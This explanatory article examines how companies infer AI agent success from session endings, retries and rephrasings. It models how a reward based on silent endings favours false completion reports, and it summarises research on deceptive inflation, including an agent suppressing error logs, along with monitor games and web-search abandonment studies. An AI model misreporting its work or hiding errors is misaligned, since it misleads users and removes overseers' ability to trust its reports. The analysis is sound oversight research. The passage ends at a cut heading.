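# Session Endings, Retries and Abandonment as Signals of Whether an AI Agent Succeeded

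## What a session record shows and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching, editing files, running commands or filling in forms, and then reports back. The company that runs the agent rarely has a direct way to learn whether the task succeeded, but it does have a log of what the user did next. Many companies infer the outcome from that log and label the session as resolved, abandoned or escalated. They use these labels to decide which version to ship and, in some products, to train the agent.

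Suppose a retailer's nightly job for importing supplier prices into a database starts failing, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent opens the error log, changes how the script parses dates, and writes a completion message, a closing report of what it did. The message says the import works again, and the developer closes the window. The record of this session (one continuous stretch of interaction between a user and an agent) contains a request, some file edits, the completion message and an ending. It is a silent ending, meaning that no complaint, retry or request for help follows within the observation window, the time the company waits before it finalizes the label.

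At least three explanations fit the record. She may have run the job, seen the prices load and had no reason to reply (solved). She may have seen at once that the dates were never the problem, decided that fixing the script herself would be faster than more prompting, and done so (gave up). Or she may have believed the message, and the job failed again at two in the morning (misled).

Web search has had this ambiguity for years, because a results page that displays the answer leaves the user nothing to click. When a user leaves because the page already met the need, it is called good abandonment. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) had trained judges review recordings of whole search sessions. Of 1,895 queries without a click, the judges marked 53.2% successful and 46.8% unsuccessful. The sample deliberately over-represents difficult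 sessions, so these percentages don't estimate the success rate in ordinary traffic, and the judges did not ask the users. Still, giving all these queries the same label would have been wrong for about half of them.

Users who give up have sometimes complained earlier in the conversation. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) drew 2,000 complaints at random from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant and found that over 83% of the interactions stopped right after a poor reply to the complaint. A company that checks only the last exchange will see that the user left quietly, but it has to check the turn before to find the complaint. The developer with the import job never complained, so neither check would catch her.

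Misled users are the hardest to find in real logs, since they do not know that anything is wrong. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 44 personas, asked agents to do tasks on websites, and then stated whether it believed each task was done. In 800 failed runs of tasks such as sending an email or booking a stay, the simulated users judged the task done in 56% on delivery, and in 27% after they saw what had changed on the site. Users and the automatic checker sometimes disagreed because the user had asked the agent to stop at a draft and the checker required the final step. Among 205 runs that lost points for other reasons, users judged the work done in 55% of those where the agent misreported the outcome, against 41% of the rest. *PersonaCUABench* warns against treating simulated users' ratings as a substitute for real ones.

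A little algebra shows why the three histories collapse into one record. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a positive signal, such as copying an answer, as a product: Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user liked the answer and T is 1 if the user was disposed to act on it. A missing copy event (Y = 0) therefore covers people who disliked the answer and also people who liked it and simply read it. Complaints have a similar structure. Let F be 1 if the work failed, N be 1 if the user noticed, and W be 1 if the user thought it worth writing back. A complaint appears only when F × N × W = 1. The solved session has F = 0, the misled one N = 0, the one where she gave up W = 0, and the log contains the same zero each time. (The formula ignores people who complain about correct work, and they exist too.)

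### The events and their possible meanings

Besides session endings, a company can log retries and re-prompts. A retry is any second attempt at the same task, whether the user regenerates the answer, rephrases the request or starts a new session. A re-prompt is any further message in the same session. The table shows what each event may mean when the agent failed and when it did not.

| Event | If the agent failed | If the agent did not fail |
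|---|---|---|
| Ending: the user closes the session | The user gave up, or believed a false report of success | The user has what she needs, or has left to test it |
| Time-out: the system closes the session after a fixed period without activity | The user is repairing the work by hand | The user is reading, or in a meeting, and will return |
| Regeneration: the user requests another answer to the same message | The answer was wrong or incomplete | Curiosity, or a wish to compare options |
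| Rephrased request: the same task in new words | The agent misunderstood | The first wording was vague, or the user now wants something slightly different |
| New session on the same task | The earlier fix did not hold | A routine job has come round again |
| Re-prompt in the same session | The user corrects or rejects the work | The user starts the next step or answers the agent's question |
| Interruption: the user stops the agent mid-run | The agent was on the wrong track | The user remembered a requirement, or supervises closely |
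| Escalation: a human takes over | The agent could not solve the problem | Company rules require human approval |
| Explicit rating: a thumb or a number of stars | A low score for bad work, or a high one from a misled user | A high score, or a low one for a correct answer the user disliked |

Researchers disagree about how to interpret silence by default. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) lists session abandonment as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction, along with thumbs-down clicks and tool errors. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) cautions that when a system opens a conversation and the user does not respond, the user may still have found the message useful. Some companies even count silence in customer service as a resolution. In the instructions for simulated users in *MapSatisfyBench* (2026), a test of map assistants, one sample user leaves with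 "Got it, thanks" and another with "Forget it". The same end-of-conversation marker follows both, so the marker alone does not show whether the user was satisfied.

Time-outs and new sessions depend on how the company defines the end of a session. Hwang and colleagues close a search session after 30 minutes without activity, which they describe as a standard convention. Under that rule, a developer who tests the import for forty minutes and comes back angry is recorded as ending one session silently and starting another. Connecting the two requires data that an operator may lack. Anthropic can link requests across sessions in its own coding product, but has to analyze actions in isolation when other companies build on its models.

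An interruption can mean that the agent failed or that the user changed the request. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, a user asked for a change to a README file, stopped the agent when it started installing software, and repeated the request word for word. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents on interruptions in which users add a detail, correct their own mistake or drop a constraint. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupt it more often during complex tasks. Counting every interruption as a failure would therefore make the agent appear to serve its most experienced users worst.

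The text of a re-prompt shows whether it is pushback, meaning that it corrects or rejects the agent's work or reports that the work failed. Counting messages cannot distinguish pushback from "great, now add the tests". Companies and researchers therefore often use a language model as a judge, giving it the transcript and written criteria and recording its verdict. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) counts a message as pushback if the person corrected, rejected, interrupted or redirected the agent because of what it did. It excludes messages that supply the next step or information the agent could not have had. A question that casts doubt on one of the agent's choices counts as a correction, even if it is polite.

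Such judges make many errors. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort every follow-up message in a set of conversations into six types, and it matched the human labels 49% of the time. Humans also find this hard. The paper's annotators reached an agreement score of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Newer and larger models do better on simpler questions but lean toward approval. Hong and colleagues gave 26 models 1,000 responses that had drawn positive user feedback and 1,000 that had drawn negative feedback. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate, correctly identified 89.1% of the positive cases and 61.5% of the negative ones. Even a better model would have only the completion message that the developer had, unless the agent ran the import during the session and left the output in the log.

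### Why companies rely on behavior at all

Companies can ask users whether a session succeeded, but few users answer. Explicit feedback is a rating that the user gives on purpose, while implicit feedback is ordinary behavior that the company treats as a judgment. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports that users of a coding assistant for professional developers gave a thumbs up or down on 0.6% of about 36,000 turns, and in 2% of conversations. The paper attributes this to a lack of motivation to stop working and give a rating. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that prompted users for one to five stars after every stretch of work, but users rated only about 5% of sessions. Poor design is part of the reason. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues,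 2026) examined 32 products and found feedback tools that were hard to discover and unclearly worded.

The users who do rate sessions are also unusual. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyzes conversations with the Claude assistant, notes that they select themselves and may favor sessions that went notably well or badly. Collecting more ratings in the same way would not fix this. For agent work, even a rating from every user would often come too early to reflect whether the work succeeded. The developer could rate the session in the afternoon, but the import runs at night, on a server that the agent's maker cannot inspect.

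Behavioral signals are more common than explicit ratings. Nam and colleagues found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times the rate of thumbs ratings, and their automatic labels matched human ones in 75% of the cases they checked. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded the mouse movements and, by webcam, the gaze of 59 paid participants. Those signals raised a model's accuracy at predicting which responses people preferred from 55% to 64%.

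Most of this data is ambiguous, though. Hong and colleagues flagged 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrasings in 40,000 sessions, compared with 199 complaints and 65 clicks on the dislike button. A company that builds its negative labels from such data is mostly labeling retries, and it has to guess why people tried again.

Behavioral signals also have selection problems. Wang and colleagues point out that people copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation, so the absence of copying means different things in the two settings. Abandonment rates also depend partly on users' temperament. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), a test of shopping agents, users with an impatient, skeptical or efficiency-first style left early in 27% to 32% of sessions, compared with 12% to 19% for more tolerant users.

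### How a label changes an agent

Reinforcement learning is the most direct way for these labels to affect an agent. The agent attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and training makes behavior that earns higher rewards more likely. A company can take the reward straight from the label, say 1 for resolved and 0 for escalated. Or it can train a separate reward model to predict whether a user would approve of a response, then train the agent to maximize that predicted approval, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Either way, an error in the labels becomes part of what the agent is trained to optimize.

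The company can also use labels to filter training data, keeping the sessions with good labels and training the model to imitate the agent's side of them. Nam and colleagues suggest using their sentiment score to pick these sessions. If the developer's session is labeled "resolved" but the fix was wrong, the model learns from both the wrong fix and the agent's message announcing it. Filtering by praise is also risky. Liu and colleagues found users in public chat logs who praised a model for going along with requests it should have refused, and report that training toward praised responses and away from criticized ones can make a model worse.

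A company can also use these signals without changing the model's parameters, by running an A/B test. It assigns users or conversations at random to two versions of the product and compares a metric. Heule and Katz describe such tests for a coding agent in *Continually improving our agent harness*. Their metrics include how much of the agent's code stays in the project over time and a language model's interpretation of the user's reply. The winning version ships and becomes the baseline for the next test, so a long series of tests moves the product toward whatever the metric measures. Random assignment accounts for differences in temperament, since impatient users land in both groups, but it doesn't help when the new version changes what the behavior means. Hwang and colleagues don't use their search metric when a redesign changes which page signals they can collect, because an interface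 change can mechanically alter scrolling and reading time. A version that writes more convincing completion messages creates the same problem, without any missing data to reveal it.

Reward hacking is behavior that raises a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, but a filter or a series of A/B tests can also favor such behavior, even without any intent to deceive. If a user's silence counts as success, and users stop replying more often after a confident report than after a tentative one, confident reports will score higher whether or not the import runs.

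## A worked example: how a silent ending rewards a confident report

A small model with fictional numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, shows how this incentive works but not how strong it is in any real product.

Suppose a company trains a coding agent with a single reward, which is 1 if the session ends silently and 0 if the user retries, complains or asks for help within the observation window. The agent solves a share p of its tasks. After a solved task, the user leaves silently with probability s and otherwise writes back even though the work is fine, perhaps because they don't understand it.

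After a failure, the agent can write one of two completion messages. An honest message tells the developer that the import still doesn't run, and she retries or complains with probability c. A false completion report tells her that it runs. She notices the failure within the window with probability d, and then she writes back. Otherwise the session ends silently. The expected reward per session is:

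- with honest reports: ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)
- with false reports: ps + (1 − p)(1 − d)

Both versions solve the same tasks, so the term ps cancels in the comparison, and false reports earn (1 − p)(c − d) more. With p = 0.7, s = 0.95, c = 0.8 and d = 0.3, a thousand sessions come out like this:

| Per 1,000 sessions | Honest reports | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, silent ending | 665 | 665 |
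| Solved, user writes back | 35 | 35 |
| Failed, user retries or complains | 240 | 90 |
| Failed, silent ending | 60 | 210 |
| Average reward | 0.725 | 0.875 |

True success is 70% in both columns. An A/B test would still show silent endings rising from 72.5% with honest reports to 87.5% with false ones, and the company would ship the second version. The label also becomes less informative, because the share of silent endings that follow solved tasks falls from about 92% (665 of 725) to 76% (665 of 875).

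An honest agent earns 0.2 + 0.75p, so it would have to get much better at its job, solving 90% of its tasks, to reach the same reward of 0.875. False reports also weaken the incentive to solve tasks. Each extra solved task adds 0.75 to the honest agent's reward but only 0.25 to the dishonest agent's, because most of the dishonest agent's failures are already counted as successes.

If the agent reports only some failures as successes, its reward rises in proportion to that share, so training favors each small increase. Whether false reports raise or lower the reward depends only on c and d. The success rate p affects the size of the change, and even an agent that solves 95% of its tasks gains 0.025 per session from false reports. A low d is plausible, given how often the simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* accepted failed runs.

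### Why a one-off audit does not fix the labels

A careful company might check the label before training on it. Its engineers rerun the work from a sample of the honest version's sessions and find that the label is right 90.5% of the time. The share of silent endings is only 2.5 percentage points above the true success rate. They also find that solved tasks end silently 95% of the time (the true-positive rate, t) and failed tasks 20% of the time (the false-positive rate, f).

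With these rates they can correct the raw figure. If S is the share of silent endings and θ the true success rate, then S = tθ + f(1 − θ), and solving for θ gives

θ = (S − f) / (t − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named for a 1978 paper in epidemiology. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic way to estimate how common something is when the test for it makes errors. For the honest version, it gives (0.725 − 0.2) / 0.75 = 70%, which is correct.

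Then training changes the agent's reports, and failed tasks now end silently 70% of the time. If the engineers measure that new rate, the formula gives (0.875 − 0.7) / 0.25 = 70%, the same as before. If they reuse the old rate of 0.2, they get (0.875 − 0.2) / 0.75 = 90%. The outdated correction overstates the improvement by 20 points, compared with 15 for the raw label.

The correction works when the agent improves but the error rates stay the same. If the honest agent started solving 80% of its tasks, 80% of sessions would end silently, and the formula would return 80% with the old rates. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls the necessary assumption confusion-matrix stability. In its tests, which changed the share of good answers but not the error rates, the corrected estimates were off by less than 0.7 points on average. The assumption fails when the agent changes how it reports failure.

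*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives a general rule for calculating the error in a comparison of two versions. Each version's net error is its false positives minus its false negatives, both as shares of all sessions, and the error in the comparison is the difference between the two net errors. Here the net error is 0.06 − 0.035 = 0.025 for the honest version and 0.21 − 0.035 = 0.175 for the other. The difference is 0.15, so the whole apparent gain is labeling error.

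Crayton found a distortion of this kind in a study of how models respond to pressure. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims. Overall the scorer looked reliable, with an F1 score of 0.916 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, and one apparent effect of 9.3 points shrank to 2.3 when a second language model labeled the same cases. The samples per prompt were small enough that the false-positive rates might be equal, and no human checked the labels.

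An outdated correction can reverse a result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but a language model acting as judge put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using one set of error rates for both models, widened that deficit to 33 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval from −64 to +53 points. A different estimator, which starts from the share of correct answers in each model's own hand-checked sample, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap at about 15 points.

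So the company has to repeat the audit for every version, and each audit becomes harder as the reports become more convincing. A false-positive rate estimated from 100 failed sessions can easily be off by five percentage points. For the honest version, that error moves the corrected success rate by about two points. For the version with false reports, measuring the false-positive rate as 0.65 instead of 0.70 gives a corrected success rate of 75%, and measuring it as 0.75 gives 62.5%.

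In the extreme case, users notice a false report so rarely that failed tasks end silently 95% of the time, as often as successful ones. Then t − f is zero, the formula has no answer, and the share of silent endings carries no information about success. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar breakdown with agents that handle transactions for real customers. An automatic check flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the correction couldn't recover any of them.

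### A penalty for false reports discovered later

Some failures come to light after the label is final. The import job fails at two in the morning, and the developer reports it the next day. Suppose the company can trace such a failure to the earlier session and subtract a penalty L from its reward. Let q be the probability, among all false reports, that this happens. The expected reward with false reports becomes

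ps + (1 − p)(1 − d − Lq),

and honest reports earn more when Lq > c − d.

With c − d = 0.5 and q = 0.25, L must exceed 2, twice the reward for a success, because the company catches only a quarter of the false reports this way. At L = 3, false reports earn 0.65 and honest reporting earns 0.075 more.

A high q is hard to achieve because the developer may repair the script herself, blame the supplier's file, or report the problem in a new session that nobody connects to the first. If the company traces only 5% of false reports, L must exceed 10. With a penalty that large, a single failure traced to the wrong session cancels the reward from ten successes. An agent could protect itself by hedging about work it had finished correctly, which the model doesn't allow for but real training might.

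### When the advantage disappears

False reports stop scoring higher than honest ones when d reaches c. The simplest way to raise d that far is to detect errors quickly, for example by having the agent run the import in front of the developer before reporting, so that she sees the error at once. With d at 0.9, false reports score 0.695 and honest ones score 0.725.

The advantage also reverses if users accept honest failure reports. Suppose the agent writes that it couldn't repair the import and that the database account seems to lack a permission. The developer leaves without replying and goes to the database administrator. If most users react this way and c falls to 0.2, honest reports earn 0.905 while false reports still earn 0.875. But the label becomes less accurate, because only 73% of the honest agent's silent endings now follow solved tasks. A company that checks only the incentive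 or only the label's accuracy can therefore miss a problem with the other.

A longer observation window raises d because more users discover the failure before the label is final, but it may not raise d enough. If the company extends the window to include all the late discoveries from the previous section, d rises from 0.3 to 0.55, and false reports still earn 0.8 against 0.725. Waiting turns a reward of 1 into 0, which is the same as a penalty of L = 1, but L has to exceed 2 here.

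In theory, the problem goes away if the window is long enough. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study feedback from people who see what happened after they took the AI's advice. They prove that as people see further into the consequences, their feedback approaches that of someone who saw them all. The bound on the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor with each further step, because the proof gives later consequences less weight. In their simulated conversations, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while users' real benefit fell. Since waiting for real outcomes is slow and can harm people, they show evaluators simulated outcomes instead.

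### An agent that asks a question first

Before starting, the agent can also ask which date format the supplier uses. If the developer answers, the agent solves the task 90% of the time and reports any failure honestly. One developer in five never answers, and the agent does no work in those sessions. Overall it solves 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of tasks, slightly more than the agent that starts right away.

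The asking agent's reward depends on how the company treats sessions where its question goes unanswered. The answered sessions earn 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875 on average. If the company drops sessions without finished work from the data, 0.875 is also the agent's overall reward, and asking earns the same reward as lying did. If the company scores those sessions as zero, the average is 0.70, which is below the 0.725 earned by the honest agent that guesses, even though the asking agent solves more tasks. If the company applies the original rule literally, an unanswered question counts as a silent ending and earns 1, so the average is 0.90, more than false reports earned.

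Each of these choices creates a bad incentive. Scoring silence as 1 rewards questions that drive users away. Dropping the sessions lets an agent hide its failures. If it could predict the 30% of tasks it was going to fail and asked a pointless question on each, only solved tasks would remain in the data. Its reward would be 0.95, but its true success rate would still be 70%. (Cursor had a related problem with clarifying questions from Composer, its coding model.) Scoring the sessions as zero prevents both problems but discourages useful questions. In this example, asking improves true success if fewer than 22% of users leave the question unanswered, but it improves the reward only if fewer than 17% do.

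### The formal result on evaluators who see only part of the work

The model above assumes a fixed rate at which users notice failures. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) proves a more general result about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose the better of two attempts and the agent trains on a reward inferred from their choices.

In this setup, the agent sees the full state of its environment, while the human evaluator sees only observations, such as a log. She forms a belief by assigning a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced the log. She then compares the two attempts by their expected value under that belief. She prefers the better-looking attempt with probability σ(β × difference in expected value), where σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1 and β measures how consistently she chooses.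 The training method treats her choices as if she had seen everything.

Given unlimited comparisons, training under these assumptions maximizes J_obs, the average apparent value of the agent's work. The company wants to maximize J, the work's average true value. An attempt's overestimation error is how much better it looks than it is, and its underestimation error is how much worse it looks. J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error across all attempts.

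An agent shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference agent, if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher. The paper also describes overjustification, where an agent reduces underestimation error but achieves less true value, for example by filling the log with proof of its work. The main theorem applies when the agent that looks best isn't truly best and the truly best agent doesn't look best. The agent that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best one.

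In the proof, the agent that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its gap J_obs − J must be larger. The gap can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. The theorem also requires that each state always produces the same observation.

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. The agent can redirect error messages away from the log. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator thinks the agent either skipped the installation or hid a failure. If she considers hiding unlikely enough, training teaches the agent to hide errors. In a simulation with an artificial evaluator, the agent switched to visible errors at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. In a second example, suspicion also leads to bad behavior. The evaluator doubts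 that a quiet log means success, so the agent learns to produce a long log that she would rather not read.

The worked example fits the definition of deceptive inflation if J_obs measures silent endings and J measures solved tasks. With false reports, overestimation error rises from 0.06 to 0.21 and J_obs from 0.725 to 0.875. But the theorem doesn't apply, because both versions solve 70% of their tasks, so J is the same for both. It would apply if J also counted the harm of misleading the developer, who now finds out at night that her prices are missing.

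A more important limit is that the theorem covers an error missing from a log, but not a completion message claiming that the import works. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. They explicitly exclude AI systems that tell people how their actions turned out, such as one that manages a user's assets and falsely assures her that they are growing. Persuasive messages probably make the problem worse, since they give the agent another way to shape what the evaluator believes, but the paper doesn't prove this.

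The evaluator is also an idealization. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't compute expected values over every possible sequence of events. Their evaluator compares two attempts, which a user who leaves doesn't do. The theorem is about the best possible agent under unlimited data, so it doesn't predict how far a real training run will go.

If the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about the environment, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear. The paper calls this case unrealistic, but users can get somewhat closer to it by learning to distrust the agent. Suppose that in the worked example d rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.9 as the share of failures reported as successes goes from 0% to 100%. Training that treats the current level of distrust as fixed keeps pushing that share up until d reaches c, which happens when the agent lies about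 83% of its failures. By then its reward is back to 0.725, so lying no longer raises its reward, and users have to check every report.

### Later theory

One response is to model what users believe. Lang and colleagues show that a company that knew the evaluator's beliefs could correct for them. In three of four small tests, this led to the truly best agent, though they attribute one of those results to luck. The remaining obstacle is ambiguity, because if a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, the company can't tell from the evaluator's choices how much she minds the suppression.

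Lang and Forré (2025) develop this approach in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They replace beliefs about whole sequences of events with beliefs about features, which are properties of the work that matter to the person. In the import session, one feature is "the prices load", and the developer leaves because she believes it is present. A company that knew this would treat her silence as approval of working imports, not of whatever the agent did to the script. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs, across everything she might observe, vary enough to separate all the feature combinations that can occur. They propose using large AI models to approximate those beliefs but don't test this. A product company would also have to infer beliefs from users who left without writing anything.

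Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, are more pessimistic. They adapt an economic model of employees who neglect the parts of a job that nobody measures. In their version, an agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Let w be the weight the company gives an aspect, and λ the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the company's real goal, drives the agent. An unmeasured aspect has a weight of only (1 − λ)w in the agent's decisions, while a measured one also gets credit from the evaluation. In equilibrium, the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured aspects than the company would want.

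Wang and Huang argue that tools make this worse, because each tool can fail alone or in combination with others. They assume at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 aspects of quality for T tools, where α is the fraction of tool pairs that interact. With α = 0.1 and one check per tool, the checks cover at most 69% of the aspects for 10 tools and 34% for 40. This conclusion depends heavily on assuming that each interaction must be measured separately. A test that loads a supplier file and checks the database for the prices would catch many bad interactions at once, though it wouldn't show which one caused the failure.

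Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, describe conditions under which the agent does behave honestly. They add a monitor, a second model that reads the full record of the agent's work and is rewarded for exposing deception. A verifier checks the monitor's accusations and penalizes the agent for the valid ones. Every equilibrium of this game is honest if the verifier is perfect, at least one of the truly best agents is honest, and the expected penalty for deception exceeds what the agent gains from evaluation error.

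In this example, false reports gain 0.15 from evaluation error and lose 0.3 × Lq in expected penalties, so the condition again reduces to Lq > 0.5. Li and colleagues also prove a version for imperfect verifiers. It requires the verifier's worst average scoring error to stay below half the reward for a correct accusation, and the penalty to meet a stricter condition.

They tested the method on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it beat the strongest alternative by 39.8% in tasks completed without deception. But the monitor can use only what is in the record. If the agent changes the script and never runs the import, the record may show that the claim of success was untested, but not whether it was false.

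## Web search: satisfied users who leave and a bug that raised usage

Search companies faced this problem long before anyone sold AI agents. The studies below, published between 2009 and 2022, cover most of the ways a company can misinterpret a user's departure.

Search companies originally treated a query without a click as a failure. *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) describes how this changed once results pages began to answer questions directly.

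### How many departures were good

Li, Huffman and Tokuda introduced the term "good abandonment" in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009) and tried to estimate how common it was. They drew 3,600 abandoned queries from a week of Google's logs in autumn 2008, covering phones and computers in the United States, Japan and China. A query counted as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again for 24 hours, so the sample excluded anyone who retried within that time.

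The logs didn't show what people wanted, so the three authors used their own judgment. They first read each query without looking at the results and asked whether an ideal results page could answer it. "1 USD in GBP" qualified, while "free ringtones" didn't, because that user wanted a download. They also included the queries they marked "maybe", since they were after an upper bound. These are the shares of abandoned queries that a results page could in theory have answered:

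| Country | Phone | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

They then checked what Google had returned. A search for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport into New York passed the first test but failed the second, because the page gave no fare. Among queries that had passed the first test, the page clearly or possibly answered an average of 70% of those from phones and 56% of those from computers. For the United States, this means that about 36% of abandoned phone queries and 14% of abandoned computer queries were likely good abandonments. Most abandoned queries were therefore probably failures, but too many were successes to treat every departure as a failure.

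Li and colleagues knew that their judgments could be wrong. One of them, while watching a basketball game, searched on his phone for IUPUI, one of the teams playing. He learned from the results page which university it was and stopped there. Under their rules, he had wanted the university's website and left without it, even though he had found what he needed on the results page.

Their abandonment rates also leave out searches that people have stopped making, and no judge could correct for that. Searches for local businesses were the largest group of potentially good abandonments on Chinese computers but under 3% of those on Chinese phones. They suggest that phone users may have stopped trying, since Google's results for such searches were often poor.

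*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) surveyed searchers and also asked them, as they left, why they were leaving. One in five abandonments had nothing to do with satisfaction.

### Predicting which departures were good

In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues tried to separate good from bad abandonment automatically. They gave 60 participants five search tasks on a phone, such as finding a recent sports score, and asked them to rate their satisfaction after each. The researchers then trained a classifier on how participants scrolled, how long each part of the page stayed on screen, and what else they searched for. Satisfaction was associated with viewing a direct answer for longer, and dissatisfaction with longer scrolling.

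On 461 abandoned queries, the classifier was right 75% of the time, only slightly better than the 68% it would have scored by labeling every query a failure. The researchers also tested an "optimistic" rule, which counts a query as successful if the user neither clicks a result nor reformulates the query. This rule, which is close to treating silence as success, was right 61% of the time. Only 45% of the queries it labeled successful actually were. Some of its errors probably came from people who switched to a very different query, which the rule wouldn't count as a reformulation.

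Participants rated whole tasks, so the researchers labeled the last query of a satisfying task a success and every earlier one a failure. This assumes that a follow-up query means the previous query failed. In a second test, paid judges labeled 3,895 real queries from screenshots. The judges agreed on 73% of them, and the classifier reached 68% accuracy, compared with 55% for labeling every query a failure.

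Adding information about what was on the page, such as whether it contained a weather box, raised accuracy to 78% on the participants' queries. Williams and colleagues left this information out of their main model because the search engine controls it. If weather boxes predict satisfaction, an engine optimized for predicted satisfaction may start showing them to everyone. They call such features endogenous and preferred exogenous ones, which depend mainly on what the user does, though they note that the line between the two is blurry.

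Machmouchi (2019), in *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction*, recounts that Bing first treated the presence of certain page elements as a sign of success and eventually moved to the user's behavior across the whole session. Predicting whether an abandoned search had satisfied the user remained hard. Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva (2020), in *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements*, had users' own ratings for 107 abandoned searches, and their best model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That score is uncertain because the data included only 30 bad abandonments.

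### The Bing bug

An increase in activity can mislead a company, just as a lack of activity can. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test in which a bug made Bing show very poor results to some of its users. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set query share (Bing's portion of all searches) and revenue per search as top-level goals, so the broken version looked very successful by those measures.

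This happened because people who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and the ads became more attractive next to bad results. The paper compares this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses its customers.

To find a better metric, they split the number of distinct queries per month into three factors:

distinct queries / month = users / month × sessions / user × distinct queries / session

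Repeats of the same query within half an hour count once, and sessions follow the usual 30-minute cutoff. In an A/B test, the engineers decide how many users see each version, so the number of users doesn't measure quality. The remaining measure is queries per user, which equals sessions per user times queries per session.

More sessions per user usually suggests that people like the product enough to return, while more queries per session usually suggests that they need more attempts to find something. As an invented example, suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, for a total of 20 queries. If bad results raise her queries per session to 2.4 and her sessions fall to 9.2, she makes about 22 queries, or 10% more, even though she uses Bing less often and gets less from each visit.

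Kohavi and colleagues concluded that sessions per user was the key metric to increase, and made it a central part of the criterion Bing used to judge experiments. In *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of a later book, Kohavi, Tang and Xu write that Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of user experience.

They were more careful about queries per session. Fewer queries are better only if users complete their tasks, because the number also falls when people give up after one try.

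### Reformulated queries as complaints

Comparing the wording and timing of a second query with those of the first reveals more than knowing only that someone searched again. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a user looking for news of a fatal accident in Greenfield, Minnesota. The user opened an article and stayed for 36 seconds, which counted as satisfaction by the usual 30-second standard. But the article was about a different accident two years earlier, and the user then searched again in more detail.

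The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, examined pairs of consecutive queries in a week of search logs and checked whether the first query had led to a click followed by at least 30 seconds without further search activity. Such clicks were 30% less common than average when the second query shared a word with the first and came within five minutes, but 40% more common than average when an overlapping query came after more than five minutes. The researchers suggest that some of these later searchers were satisfied and searching further, like someone who finds Christmas crafts for children and then looks for easy snowman crafts.

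From this and a set of labeled queries, they derived a rule that a similar query within about five minutes signals dissatisfaction. A model that used such query features and no clicks predicted satisfaction better than models based on clicks, and combining the two worked best. The simple rule has exceptions. For example, a user who looks up the heights of ten celebrities in quick succession types ten similar queries but may be satisfied by every answer.

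### How Alexa learned from rephrased requests

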